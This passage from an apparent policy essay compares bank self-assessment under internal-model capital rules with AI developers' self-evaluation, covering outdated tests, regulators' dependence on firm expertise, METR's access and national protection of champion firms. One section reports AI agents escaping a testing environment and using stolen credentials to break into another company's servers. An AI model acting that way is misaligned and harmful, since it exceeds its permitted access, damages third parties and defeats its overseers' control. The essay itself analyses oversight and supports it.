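Compliance spending can also create support for a stricter rule. A bank that has built its systems around the output floor or the new standardised approach may not want to pay for another change, and may object to a reform that mainly helps its rivals. The PRA expects its proposals to put more competitive pressure on firms that stay on the standardised approach, because firms with models would have lower costs.

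Some evidence suggests that banks' interests have diverged. In a January ISDA survey, banks representing only about half of risk-weighted assets wanted the EU to delay the trading rules to match the American timetable, according to banking.vision's *FRTB Implementation*. Europe's largest banks also disagree about the output floor. Some want to exclude market risk from it, while others want bigger savings from their credit models, according to Risk.net's *Europe’s banks can’t agree on how to fix the output floor*.

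But these banks disagree about how to loosen the floor, and none of this evidence shows a bank defending it. A bank that has adopted the stricter method does not necessarily come to support it. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that UBS and Bank of Montreal, which already operate under the new trading rules, chose the standardised approach but think their regulators could still follow the softer American rules. Investment in compliance may make banks less eager for change, but that seems insufficient to protect the floor if weakening it would save them a lot of capital.

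### AI evaluations wear out

An AI developer also has to build the means to assess itself. It needs sets of test questions, experts to write and grade them, secure systems in which to run a model, and sometimes trials with volunteers. There are no comparable official figures for these costs, but they would have to be very large to matter to the largest developers. If Anthropic spent $100 million a year on evaluations, that would be more than twice what the average American bank expected to spend on adopting Basel II, but it would equal about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

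A bank's default records generally become more useful as they grow, because a longer history includes more recessions, whereas a set of questions for testing AI models becomes less useful as the models improve. Once every new model answers nearly all the questions correctly, the test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one.

A test can become outdated quickly. When researchers released GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in November 2023, GPT-4 answered 39% of them correctly. Ten months later, OpenAI announced that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on a subset of the questions. GPQA measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, not danger, but a written test about pathogens can become outdated in the same way. Trials with volunteers may remain a useful method for longer, because they measure how much a model's help improves people's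 results, but they are slow and the developer has to repeat them for each new model.

A developer that must keep replacing its tests has little past investment to protect. If an official required a different test, the developer might lose a few months' work on one it would soon have discarded. Its software for running tests would still be useful, and it would need many of the same staff to carry out a test that someone else had designed. Past investment in evaluations therefore does even less to entrench self-assessment by AI developers than past investment in models does for banks.

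The developer may still care a lot about which test replaces the old one. A model that answers nearly every question about pathogens correctly looks dangerous, and the developer's own framework may require costly safeguards. A harder test might show that the model still lacks an essential skill, or it might only delay the safeguards. The developer would defend its right to choose the test because the result affects whether it must pay for safeguards, regardless of how much it spent on the old test.

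### Frameworks may last longer

Safety frameworks can outlast the tests they prescribe. A developer can keep a threshold such as "the model could help an untrained person make a pathogen" even after replacing every question used to test for it. Lawmakers in California and the EU have begun to build on these frameworks. Anthropic published the first major one in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's code of practice. The code has the same basic structure, and signatories still set their own risk levels.

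A developer can rewrite its framework cheaply because it is only a document. The larger switching costs would come from the auditors that Illinois will require and the verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would license. Both would hire staff and develop methods for judging frameworks that developers write. If a government later wanted to set the thresholds itself, auditors and verifiers might join developers in opposing the change, much as consultants and data vendors have an interest in banks' models. This is a prediction, since neither the audit market nor the verification market exists yet.

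The EU may provide an early test, because a harmonised standard will eventually replace its code of practice. Developers that have organised their work around the code will want the standard to resemble it. If the standard sets common risk thresholds, the current arrangement, in which each developer chooses its own, will have proved easy to change. If developers can still choose, their early frameworks will have shaped a more permanent rule, even though the tests those frameworks were written around will be long out of date.

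## Regulators' dependence on the firms' expertise

While banks built models, their supervisors learned to check them, which takes a different skill. A supervisor that has never estimated the risk of a bank's loans may struggle to prove that the bank has estimated it wrongly.

### How dependence could build up

Suppose a supervisor lets a bank use its own model to estimate the risk of its loans to companies. The bank holds the records of each borrower's accounts, payments and defaults, and employs the statisticians who turn them into estimates. The supervisor checks the method by asking whether the bank has enough data, whether independent staff have validated the model and whether past predictions came true. It does not build a second model, because that would duplicate the bank's work.

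Ten years later, the supervisor suspects that 2% of these borrowers default in a normal year, rather than the 1% the bank predicts. By then the bank has rebuilt the model several times, and almost everyone who understands it works for the bank or its consultants. The supervisor has no estimate of its own to compare with the bank's, so it asks for more documentation, which the bank supplies.

If this happens, withdrawing the permission becomes harder than refusing it would have been. When the bank applied, it had to convince the supervisor, who could refuse simply because the evidence was thin. To revoke the permission later, the supervisor needs the expertise to write reasons that will survive a review.

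Dependence on firms' expertise does not fully explain why permissions are hard to withdraw, because a bank supervisor can end one without producing a rival estimate. Once the supervisor shows that the model breaks the rules, the standardised approach supplies the replacement figure. Dependence can still keep the supervisor from finding or proving a fault.

A dependent regulator still wants to act against the industry but lacks the means, whereas a captured regulator's aims have changed. Extra money and staff should therefore make a dependent regulator tougher but have little effect on a captured one.

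### What German banks predicted and what happened

Dependence does little harm if banks' estimates are honest. The most detailed evidence that they were not comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015), a working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in revised form in 2022, took advantage of the fact that German banks adopted the IRB approach gradually from 2007.

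Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied to use internal models, but they held about half of the loans. They moved their loans to the models one portfolio at a time, following a plan they had agreed with the supervisor years earlier. The supervisor approved a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years. For several years, therefore, a bank's own estimates determined the capital requirements for some of its loans, while others remained under the standardised approach.

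The banks estimated the probability of default for both groups of loans and reported it to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, which keeps a register of all loans of at least €1.5 million. A lower estimate reduced the capital required only for the loans that had already moved. Behn and colleagues could compare the estimates with subsequent defaults from 2008 to 2012.

| | Loans under the IRB approach | Loans still awaiting approval |
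|---|---|---|
| Average predicted default rate | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Loss rate | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

Banks underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points when the estimates were used to set their capital requirements. They did so every year, through both a downturn and a recovery. Their other estimates were about right or slightly too high.

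The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, regardless of the collateral each bank held. Yet the estimate from the bank whose model counted towards capital was lower, by 22% to 45% depending on the version of the comparison.

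Under the Basel formula, the same cut in a predicted default rate saves more capital when the rate is already low. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the risk weight by about 30 percentage points, which saves €24,000 of capital on a €1 million loan at the basic 8% requirement. Cutting it from 3% to 2.5% lowers the risk weight by about 8 points and saves €6,400. If banks were understating default rates to save capital, they should have done it most for the borrowers they rated safest, and the study found this pattern. For companies with below-median predicted default rates, the underestimate was about one percentage point larger under the IRB approach, while for riskier companies there was no significant difference.

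Average loss rates on loans made under the models (the IRB approach) were similar to those on other loans, and only slightly higher in most years. The paper's abstract, which reports higher loss rates under the models, makes the difference sound larger than it was. The main problem was that banks held less capital against roughly the same losses.

The evidence that banks knew they were underestimating defaults comes from interest rates. Banks charged about 0.9 percentage points more on IRB loans, although their models rated these loans as safer. A loan officer who believed the model would have charged less. However, the register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayments and company accounts, which was possible for only a small part of the sample. Banks may also have had more market power in the portfolios they moved to IRB first, which could explain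 the higher rates. The test using the Basel formula addresses that objection for the default estimates but not for the interest rates. The evidence that banks underestimated defaults is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did so knowingly.

Behn and colleagues also answer the objection that banks may have exaggerated the risk of loans awaiting approval to look cautious. They argue that a model that overpredicted defaults would also have failed the supervisor's test, so exaggeration would only have delayed approval. The mismatch between risk weights and losses was worse under the advanced version of the approach, in which banks had the most freedom. This counts against another possible explanation, that rigid rules stopped banks from correcting their models.

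### Why the supervisor could miss it

German supervisors had approved all of these models, and banks had to validate them each year. Even so, the gap between predicted and actual defaults lasted all five years of the study, which is consistent with supervisors checking the banks' methods without being able to judge the results.

But the researchers found the bias in the Bundesbank's own records. For company loans, at least, the authorities had both the banks' predictions and the records of defaults, so they did not depend on banks for evidence that approved models were too optimistic on average.

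An average across banks is not enough to revoke a particular permission. Luck largely averages out across the whole register, which had about 51,000 IRB lending relationships in 2008, but a single model covers far fewer borrowers. Many banks have more than 100 models. Suppose one of them covers 300 companies and predicts that 1% will default each year, when the true rate is 1.8%. The bank expects three defaults and five occur. Even if the bank's estimate were correct, chance alone would produce five or more defaults in nearly one year in five, and more often if companies tend to default together. The supervisor would need many years of data to prove the model wrong from its results, and the bank would probably have replaced it by then.

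Research on other countries and industries points to the same motive. *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers in American loan syndicates, in which several banks lend together. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) finds that a bank's trading losses exceeded its own value-at-risk estimate more often in the quarter after its capital fell. According to Behn and colleagues, Becker and Opp found that insurers held much less capital once they had more discretion in calculating their requirements.

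In both banking studies, the least reliable estimates came from weakly capitalised banks, which could least survive the jump in requirements.

### What the ECB achieved when it paid for expertise

The ECB's review of internal models from 2016 to 2021 is the best test of whether money and staff can overcome regulators' dependence on banks' expertise. The review added roughly €275 billion to risk-weighted assets (RWA), which corresponds to about €22 billion of capital at the basic 8% requirement.

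The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), the project's final report, describes 200 investigations that teams carried out on the premises of 65 banks, using the same data requests and inspection methods everywhere. The investigations covered essentially all the trading models and the most important credit models, and produced over 5,800 findings, about 30% of them severe. In lending to households and small firms, 67% of investigations found at least one severe fault in the estimates of default. Where the teams examined loss given default, the figure was 95%.

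The ECB followed up with 253 decisions, about three-quarters of which restricted or modified the use of a model. A regulator that served the banks' interests would be unlikely to have done this. The decisions are good evidence that supervisors had tolerated weak models at least partly because they lacked the means to challenge them, and that a supervisor can acquire those means.

However, some of the expertise came from consultants, who worked inside the investigation teams and whom the ECB considered necessary to finish on time. GlobalCapital's *TRIM*, an opinion piece from the start of the project, put the project's cost at 15% of the ECB's supervision budget for 2017. Consultancies also work for banks, so the contracts required them to keep their teams separate and barred them from related work for a time afterwards. Those rules address conflicts of interest, but they cannot keep the consultants'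 knowledge at the ECB after the contracts end.

The ECB did not usually replace a bank's estimate with its own. Where the rules let banks design their own approach, it often told them to document, analyse and justify it better. Where the rules prescribed a calculation, such as the default rate, it was more likely to order a change. For loans to large companies and other banks, where defaults are rare, it put limits on a number of models for loss given default, so that capital could not fall too low while the bank looked for better data. A supervisor can do all of this without knowing the true risk of a loan. Detailed rules reduce its dependence on the bank because it can show that a bank has miscounted its defaults much more easily than it can show that the bank's judgement is poor.

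The review did not test whether the ECB could withdraw permissions on a large scale. The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use their models, and said its decisions were not meant to discourage their use.

### The model-change reforms of March 2026

Finding so many faults also created more work for supervisors. A bank that repairs a model usually has to ask permission for the change, and the supervisor has to examine it. According to the ECB's report, European supervisors lacked the staff to handle banks' requests even before the review began. Consultants and borrowed staff eased the shortage during the review, but the required repairs then made the shortage worse.

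The European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts the EU's detailed banking rules. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) reports that banks' requests had been "driving the supervisory agenda", which left supervisors less able to investigate their own concerns. This dependence is more ordinary than the one in the theory. Supervisors may know how to examine a suspicious model, but their experts are busy with the models that banks have asked them to examine.

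The EBA has proposed treating fewer model changes as material. A bank would still need permission for a fundamental redesign and for any change that cuts RWA by more than a set amount. It would no longer automatically need permission to change how it validates its models or overrides their ratings, or to drop years of data from an estimate. For these changes, it would give two months' notice, during which the supervisor could object. The European Commission must endorse the draft before it can apply.

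On the same day, the ECB announced the faster procedure described earlier, which lets a bank start using a material change soon after applying. The bank's own internal control staff must credibly confirm that the new model meets the rules, and until the ECB has investigated the model on site, risk weights may not fall below 98% of their current level. If a bank's current model produces RWA of €10 billion and the revised version produces €8 billion, the bank must use €9.8 billion until the investigation, so an over-optimistic revision gains it very little in the meantime.

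The 98% floor limits only reductions in RWA. If an honest revision would have raised RWA to €12 billion and the bank's version leaves them at €10 billion, the floor has no effect. The only safeguard is then the bank's own internal control staff, including the people who validate its models. In its general review of how banks manage their models, the ECB had found internal validation to be one of the areas with the most faults. The ECB now says that its review and the EBA's repair programme have substantially improved these control functions.

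There are good arguments for the change. Banks had been waiting a long time to introduce improvements, including ones the ECB had demanded, and the ECB can still insist on a full investigation first in "sensitive cases". The consultancy KPMG points out that the ECB has not defined these cases, so supervisors keep some discretion. KPMG expects more scrutiny of banks with a poor record, and warns that a later investigation could force a bank to reverse a change it has already made.

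How supervisors use the time they save will determine whether the reforms make them more dependent on banks' expertise. Banks' own requests triggered more than 90% of the ECB's on-site investigations in 2025. If the ECB now starts many more on its own initiative, it will have given up routine approvals but gained a better view of the models it distrusts. Otherwise, banks will check more of their own model changes, and the ECB's experts will gradually lose practice at checking them.

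### Who can test an AI model

Anyone can pay to use a released AI model and test it by asking it questions, whereas outsiders, including supervisors, need legal authority to examine a bank's loans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, regularly tests public models on its own tasks.

This independence has limits. A released model will usually refuse to help with a weapon, so testing its underlying ability requires a version without those safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Outsiders also cannot access a model that the developer uses only internally. Even with full access, they need tests hard enough to be informative, and those are becoming expensive.

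METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In METR's report of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025. It was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

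METR measures a task's difficulty by recording how long people take to do it. Suppose an evaluator wants three people to attempt each of 50 tasks. This would require 150 hours of skilled work if each task takes an hour, and 4,050 hours, or about two years of one person's time, if each takes 27 hours. At the current pace, the time horizon would grow tenfold in a year, and the same method would then require about twenty years of one person's time.

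AI models cannot yet design good evaluations, so a regulator without human experts cannot make up the shortage by buying access to a model. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

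Developers bear these costs too, so the costs alone do not make a regulator dependent on them. Regulators become dependent because developers have more resources. A developer with billions of dollars in quarterly revenue can pay for twenty person-years of skilled work in a single year far more easily than a nonprofit or a small government office can. The developer also sees each new model first, so it can start designing harder tests before outsiders know they will need them.

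### Access on the developer's terms

METR has also worked inside a developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody could determine from public models. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

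The agreement gave readers some protection. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its right and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The competitive reason is also plausible, since the facts an outsider would need to check the conclusion might also help a rival catch up. Bank supervisors handle this problem with professional secrecy, seeing everything but publishing little of it.

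A regulator would need the underlying evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. An official who read only the public version could accept or reject METR's conclusion but could not work out a different one. If the developer then disputed a decision based on that report, the official would have little evidence to defend it.

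Governments have set up institutes that could do this work themselves. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

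The agreements were voluntary, and the executive order of June 2026 also let developers decide whether to cooperate with federal agencies. An institute that relies on voluntary access has an incentive to keep developers willing to cooperate, for instance by accepting a short testing period or a narrow set of questions. A bank that refused to show its supervisor a model would not get permission to use it. The European Commission has powers closer to a bank supervisor's, because it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but it will still need people who know what to look for.

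### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator's access also depends on the people who answer its questions. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical point of contact in the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it, as the three explain in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

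The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. According to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work required a high degree of trust. The company gave no more specific reason.

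Korbak said he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he was given no further details. The letter says Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly.

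Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to share information with outsiders can still break a confidentiality policy, particularly if the limits are unclear. Korbak and colleagues complain that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was right to act unless they know what Korbak told METR.

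The episode matters for outside evaluation whichever side is right. OpenAI invited METR in, and METR published its report. But evaluators learn a great deal from engineers who explain which records to ask for or why a result looks odd. If engineers become unsure what they may say, evaluators could learn much less even with the same formal access. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers and Illinois's auditors would face the same risk, unless the law protected employees who answered their questions.

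Developers can hire people away from the bodies that are supposed to check them. Wang led a team at the UK institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for misaligned behaviour. Researchers can also go back, taking what they have learned with them, whereas a bank's records of past defaults stay at the bank. Regulators' dependence on firms is therefore easier to reverse for AI than for banks, if governments can pay enough to compete for staff.

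### Starting with broad principles

Schuett and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that regulators should accept this dependence at first. They recommend that lawmakers begin by requiring developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping dangerous capabilities under control, and let developers choose the methods. This is because nobody yet understands the risks well, good safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to invent better ones. A detailed rule written too early could require every developer to run a test that soon stops working.

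Under the proposal, regulators should also watch closely how developers apply the principles and urgently build up their own capacity. The requirements would then probably become more specific over time. Schuett and colleagues therefore treat the dependence as temporary, but it will be temporary only if governments carry out these two parts of the proposal as well as the first.

European banking offers some hope that a regulator can make this move. Banks started with a lot of freedom in designing their models. The rules on how to count defaults, use data and estimate losses later became much more detailed, partly because inspectors had by then seen hundreds of models and knew where they went wrong. But the ECB finished its review in 2021, fourteen years after Germany's banks adopted the IRB approach. That would be far too slow for AI, where a test can become outdated within a year.

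The American state laws do not yet give officials the kind of experience that made the European change possible. An official who reads only summaries of developers' assessments for five years will learn how developers describe their tests, but not how to design a test or recognise a bad one. Officials would learn more if the laws gave them the full tests and results from the start, under the same secrecy that protects banks' data, and funded them to repeat a few tests each year. They would then have a basis for writing specific rules and rejecting assessments they did not believe.

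## Governments' protection of leading national firms

A supervisor with enough expertise to reject a bank's model may still face opposition from its own government. A government that treats a bank's competitive success as a national interest has a reason to defend the rules that help the bank, including the bank's right to use its own models.

In ordinary lobbying, a bank asks officials for a favourable rule and they decide whether to grant it. When officials are protecting a national champion, they argue for the rule themselves, often against other countries, because their own firms would lose most from a change. Banks have no seat on the Basel Committee, but their home countries can argue for them there through their central banks and supervisors.

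Governments' protection of their leading banks often overlaps with lobbying by those banks. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a conference panel in March, records a regulator's view that lobbying by major international banks often drives the differences between countries' rules. Banks may therefore have done much to shape a government's idea of the national interest. But once the government has adopted their case, a supervisor who wants to withdraw the right of self-assessment has to overcome opposition within the state as well as from the industry.

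This kind of protection can also grow after a right is granted, which is necessary for the right to become entrenched. A government has little to defend when few of its country's banks use models, but once they have built most of their mortgage and company lending around low modelled capital requirements, a minister can plausibly say that ending the models would raise the cost of credit nationwide.

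### France and Germany against the floor

In late 2016 the Basel Committee came close to agreeing on an output floor at a meeting in Santiago, Chile, but the talks stalled for about a year. The US Federal Reserve wanted a strict floor to stop banks from gaming their models. European and Japanese regulators, whose banks relied heavily on models, objected that a high floor would penalize banks with many low-risk loans. BusinessMirror reported in October 2017 that France, home to four global banks, was the most outspoken opponent.

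Stefan Ingves, the Committee's chairman, proposed a floor rising from 45% in 2021 to 75% in 2027, and said that the "vast majority" of members supported it. François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Bank of France, called 75% unacceptable because the standardised approach would then be the real constraint on half of the international banks.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had been leaning towards accepting the plan. French officials appealed to the German government, and Germany sided with France, according to Bloomberg's *Global Bank-Capital Talks Falter as Germany Hardens Dissent*, which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. Governments are not represented on the Committee, but they would have to turn its standards into law, so negotiators could not ignore them.

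The German government defended internal models more firmly than its own central bank wanted. However, the motives Bloomberg reported had little to do with German banks. The government wanted to show solidarity with Emmanuel Macron, the new French president. It also doubted that international rules would hold, because the US Treasury had just recommended delaying two standards that the Committee had already completed.

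In October negotiators settled on a floor of 72.5%, halfway between Europe's 70% and the Americans' 75%. Stuart Graham, an analyst at Autonomous Research, estimated that this would raise total risk-weighted assets (RWA) at Europe's 40 largest banks by 14%, compared with 17% for a 75% floor. A 14% rise would reduce a capital ratio of 13% to about 11.4%. Graham expected RWA to rise by about 5–10% worldwide, so the floor would affect European banks more than most.

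The Committee adopted the 72.5% floor that December. The resistance had helped to delay it by a year and, by Graham's figures, had spared Europe's largest banks about a sixth of the increase they would have faced at 75%. Arnal and Lannoo write that the EU was among those that pushed hardest for a credible limit on models. Their claim is hard to reconcile with the 2017 press reports, at least for France and Germany.

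### How the EU softened the rule

The EU still had to write the floor into law, which gave the floor's opponents another chance. Under one proposal, the "parallel stack", a bank would calculate two requirements and meet the higher. The first would apply the floor to the international minimum, and the second would include the EU's additional requirements but use RWA without the floor. *Transposition of output floor in EU law* (2021), a memorandum supporting the idea, called it pragmatic and legally sound, and pointed out that EU legislators had asked for a reform that did not significantly increase capital requirements.

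The effect could have been large. The Basel Committee's hypothetical bank has risk-weighted assets (RWA) of 76 under its own models and 101.5 with the floor. Suppose the international requirements come to 10.5% of RWA and the EU adds 3%. With a single calculation, the bank needs capital of 13.7, which is 13.5% of 101.5. With parallel stacks, it needs only 10.7, the higher of 10.5% of 101.5 and 13.5% of 76.

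Commission officials were still considering this option in January 2021, according to MLex's *EU banks may still get output floor capital exemption* (2021). GlobalCapital's *Enria warns EU lawmakers against ‘creative approaches’ to Basel III* reports that Andrea Enria, then the ECB's top supervisor, publicly attacked the option and warned that the EU would risk its reputation if it departed from international agreements. The EU eventually rejected the parallel stack and applied the floor to a bank's total RWA.

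The EU softened the floor with exemptions instead. Agence Europe's *Commission submits reform faithful to Basel III agreement* reports that when the Commission proposed the law in October 2021, it expected capital requirements to rise by 8–9% by 2030, compared with 18.5% if it made no allowance for European conditions. Banks may use a lower risk weight for sound companies without a credit rating and, if their country allows it, for some low-risk mortgages. Derivatives and securitisations (bundles of loans sold to investors) also receive technical reliefs. The exemptions for companies and mortgages run to the end of 2032, or to the end of 2036 at the latest if the EU extends them after the European Banking Authority (EBA) evaluates each one.

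National interests made the law stricter in one respect. The Commission wanted to apply the floor only to a banking group as a whole. According to *EU lawmakers’ demand for local capital floors alarms banks*, many member states wanted each subsidiary to meet it too, although bankers complained that this would raise requirements overall. A country whose main banks belong to foreign groups has good reason to want capital kept locally, in case the parent gets into trouble. Risk.net's *Smaller EU nations stare down giants in capital floor standoff* portrayed the dispute as one between small countries and large ones. According to Eurofi, the European Parliament favoured the group-level version, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on both levels.

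### The question reopens in 2026

EU law required the Commission to review banks' competitiveness in 2028, but the Commission brought the review forward after the industry pressed for lighter rules. In March 2026 the United States, which had been the output floor's strongest advocate, proposed capital rules without one. Wilkes (2026) observes in *Europe’s next chore* that this left the EU with difficult decisions.

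On 17 July the European Commission promised "clear proposals" on the output floor and on its exemptions for unrated companies and mortgages. The Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) says respondents to its consultation disagreed about the floor's level, the risks it should cover and whether it should apply to subsidiaries. It also describes banks as important to the EU's "strategic autonomy" and to financing sectors such as defence and artificial intelligence.

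Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, played down the idea of abolishing the floor and hinted at more temporary changes, according to The Star's *Europe rethinks capital rules after US retreat* (2026). Asked whether this would damage Europe's standing, she replied that other countries were not implementing the Basel rules faithfully either. In International Banker's *Europe's Banking Future* (2026), published on 30 November, she called banks "indispensable to Europe's growth, security and sovereignty", but wrote that the reform should serve the economy, not the banking sector.

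As of early December 2026, the European Commission plans to publish legislation in the first quarter of 2027, according to its *Strengthening the EU banking sector* (2026). The Parliament and Council would then have to agree on it. Until they do, the existing floor and its temporary exemptions stay in force.

### The banks' case and the reply

European banks argue that the floor reduces lending, and that this matters more in Europe than elsewhere. Banks supply 75% of corporate lending in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Report*. An industry speaker at the Eurofi panel said that supervisors' discretionary measures had tied up about €100 billion of capital at the EU's 15 largest banks since 2021, preventing up to €1.5 trillion of financing. Those measures covered much more than the floor, and the calculation assumes that banks would use each euro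 of freed capital to support €15 of financing, when they could instead pay it out to shareholders.

The French Banking Federation (FBF) argues more narrowly that the floor raises requirements even for low-risk business, such as mortgages and lending to unrated companies, and wants the exemptions made permanent. FBF's *Restoring Banking Competitiveness to Increase the EUs Financing Capacity* (2026) estimates that its proposals would avoid tying up €42 billion of capital in France in the long term.

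*Full output floor would cut average CET1 ratio by 70bp* reports that a full output floor would have lowered European banks' capital ratios by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the downturn scenario of the EBA's latest stress test. The ECB's review of internal models had reduced them by about the same amount.

The ECB's Governing Council replied in April 2026 that the post-crisis rules had made banks stronger without limiting their ability to finance the economy, and that the floor should stay, according to Retail Banker International. A public official at the Eurofi panel said no peer-reviewed evidence supported the claimed trade-off between capital requirements and lending. Safer banks might even lend more. Arnal and Lannoo also note that rescuing weak banks after 2008 cost roughly 10–13% of the EU's GDP.

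Banks' other main complaint is that American rivals have easier rules, but the evidence conflicts. A European Commission staff paper accompanying its July document cites a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which found that regulation reduces return on equity by 0.8–1.0 percentage points more at EU banks than at American ones. Analyses by the ECB and the EBA found instead that the American framework is stricter. Arnal and Lannoo describe the ECB's result as more mixed, with existing US rules being tougher for large EU banks and slightly easier for mid-sized ones. They advise caution because the ECB published few details of its method.

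The missing American floor is a poor precedent, whichever side is right about the overall level, because the US proposal would end the use of internal models for credit risk, leaving little for a floor to limit. Arnal and Lannoo see a stronger case for relief in trading, where both systems still allow models, but would keep it narrow and temporary. They also think the EU would lose its standing to demand that others implement the Basel rules if it weakened the floor.

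### National interest or different loan books

Europe's resistance to the floor could have a reason other than protecting national champions. American banks sell many of their safest mortgages to government-backed companies, and large American firms often borrow by issuing bonds. European banks keep more safe mortgages and make more loans to large firms. The same floor therefore affects them more, and a regulator might object that it overstates their risks.

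The design of the exemptions helps separate the two explanations. Suppose a sound, unrated company borrows €100 million. A local bank without models gives the loan the standard weight of 100% and needs €8 million of capital at the basic 8% requirement. At a large bank constrained by the complete floor, the loan adds only 72.5% of its standardised weight to RWA, so the bank needs €5.8 million. The exemption lowers the standardised weight from 100% to 65%, which reduces the large bank's requirement to about €3.8 million.

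If a 100% risk weight is too high when a large bank lends to such a company, it is also too high when a local bank does. Yet the exemption helps only banks with internal models, and it depends on the bank's own estimate of the company's probability of default. That looks more like protection for large banks than a correction of a bad risk weight. The European Banking Federation and the FBF now also want to revise the standardised weights, which would help every bank. The Commission is considering whether to stop requiring a rating for these companies, but worries that fewer would then seek one, leaving investors with less information.

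Resistance to the floor also does not closely match the likely losses. In 2017 analysts at Morgan Stanley expected Scandinavian, Dutch and Swiss banks to suffer most from the floor, but France opposed it most strongly. Dutch and Finnish supervisors have since opposed relief, resisting a French regulator's push for permanent changes, according to Risk.net's *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*. France's large global banks and its greater weight in international negotiations may each explain part of this.

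French officials want different things. In *Unlocking the Banking Union*, Beau (2026), first deputy governor of the Bank of France, writes that the EU should simplify its rules while keeping to international standards and avoiding American-style deregulation. Banks' interests also differ. *Rewriting the output floor* finds that changing how the floor treats market risk would benefit some banks and hurt others, so a government that wants to help its leading banks must first decide which ones to help.

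Real differences in loan books explain why Europe as a whole objected, but they do not fully explain why France led the opposition or why the exemptions favour banks with models. National interest explains those points better. The EU still adopted the floor. National protection has lowered and delayed it, and could yet make temporary exemptions permanent, but it has not preserved an unlimited right to use internal models.

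### The race with China

The usual argument for protecting AI developers is that the United States is in military and economic competition with China. On this view, if outside checks slow American companies down, Chinese companies will catch up and the world will be no safer. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws made this case. It described the United States as in a race with its adversaries and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court.

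The argument depends on how much time the checks take. If the American lead is several months, the FRONTIER Act's three-week exchange over a recommended correction would use up little of it, and in most cases the model could stay on sale during the exchange. A licensing system that delayed each release by six months would use up much more. The argument also assumes that faster development makes the developer's country safer, which is doubtful if the risk is that the developer loses control of its own model.

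Congress has not fully accepted the race as a reason to remove checks. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt state rules but also impose federal checks. Pre-emption protects developers only if the federal rule is weaker than the state rules it replaces.

China is also tightening its control of AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need approval to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed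 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

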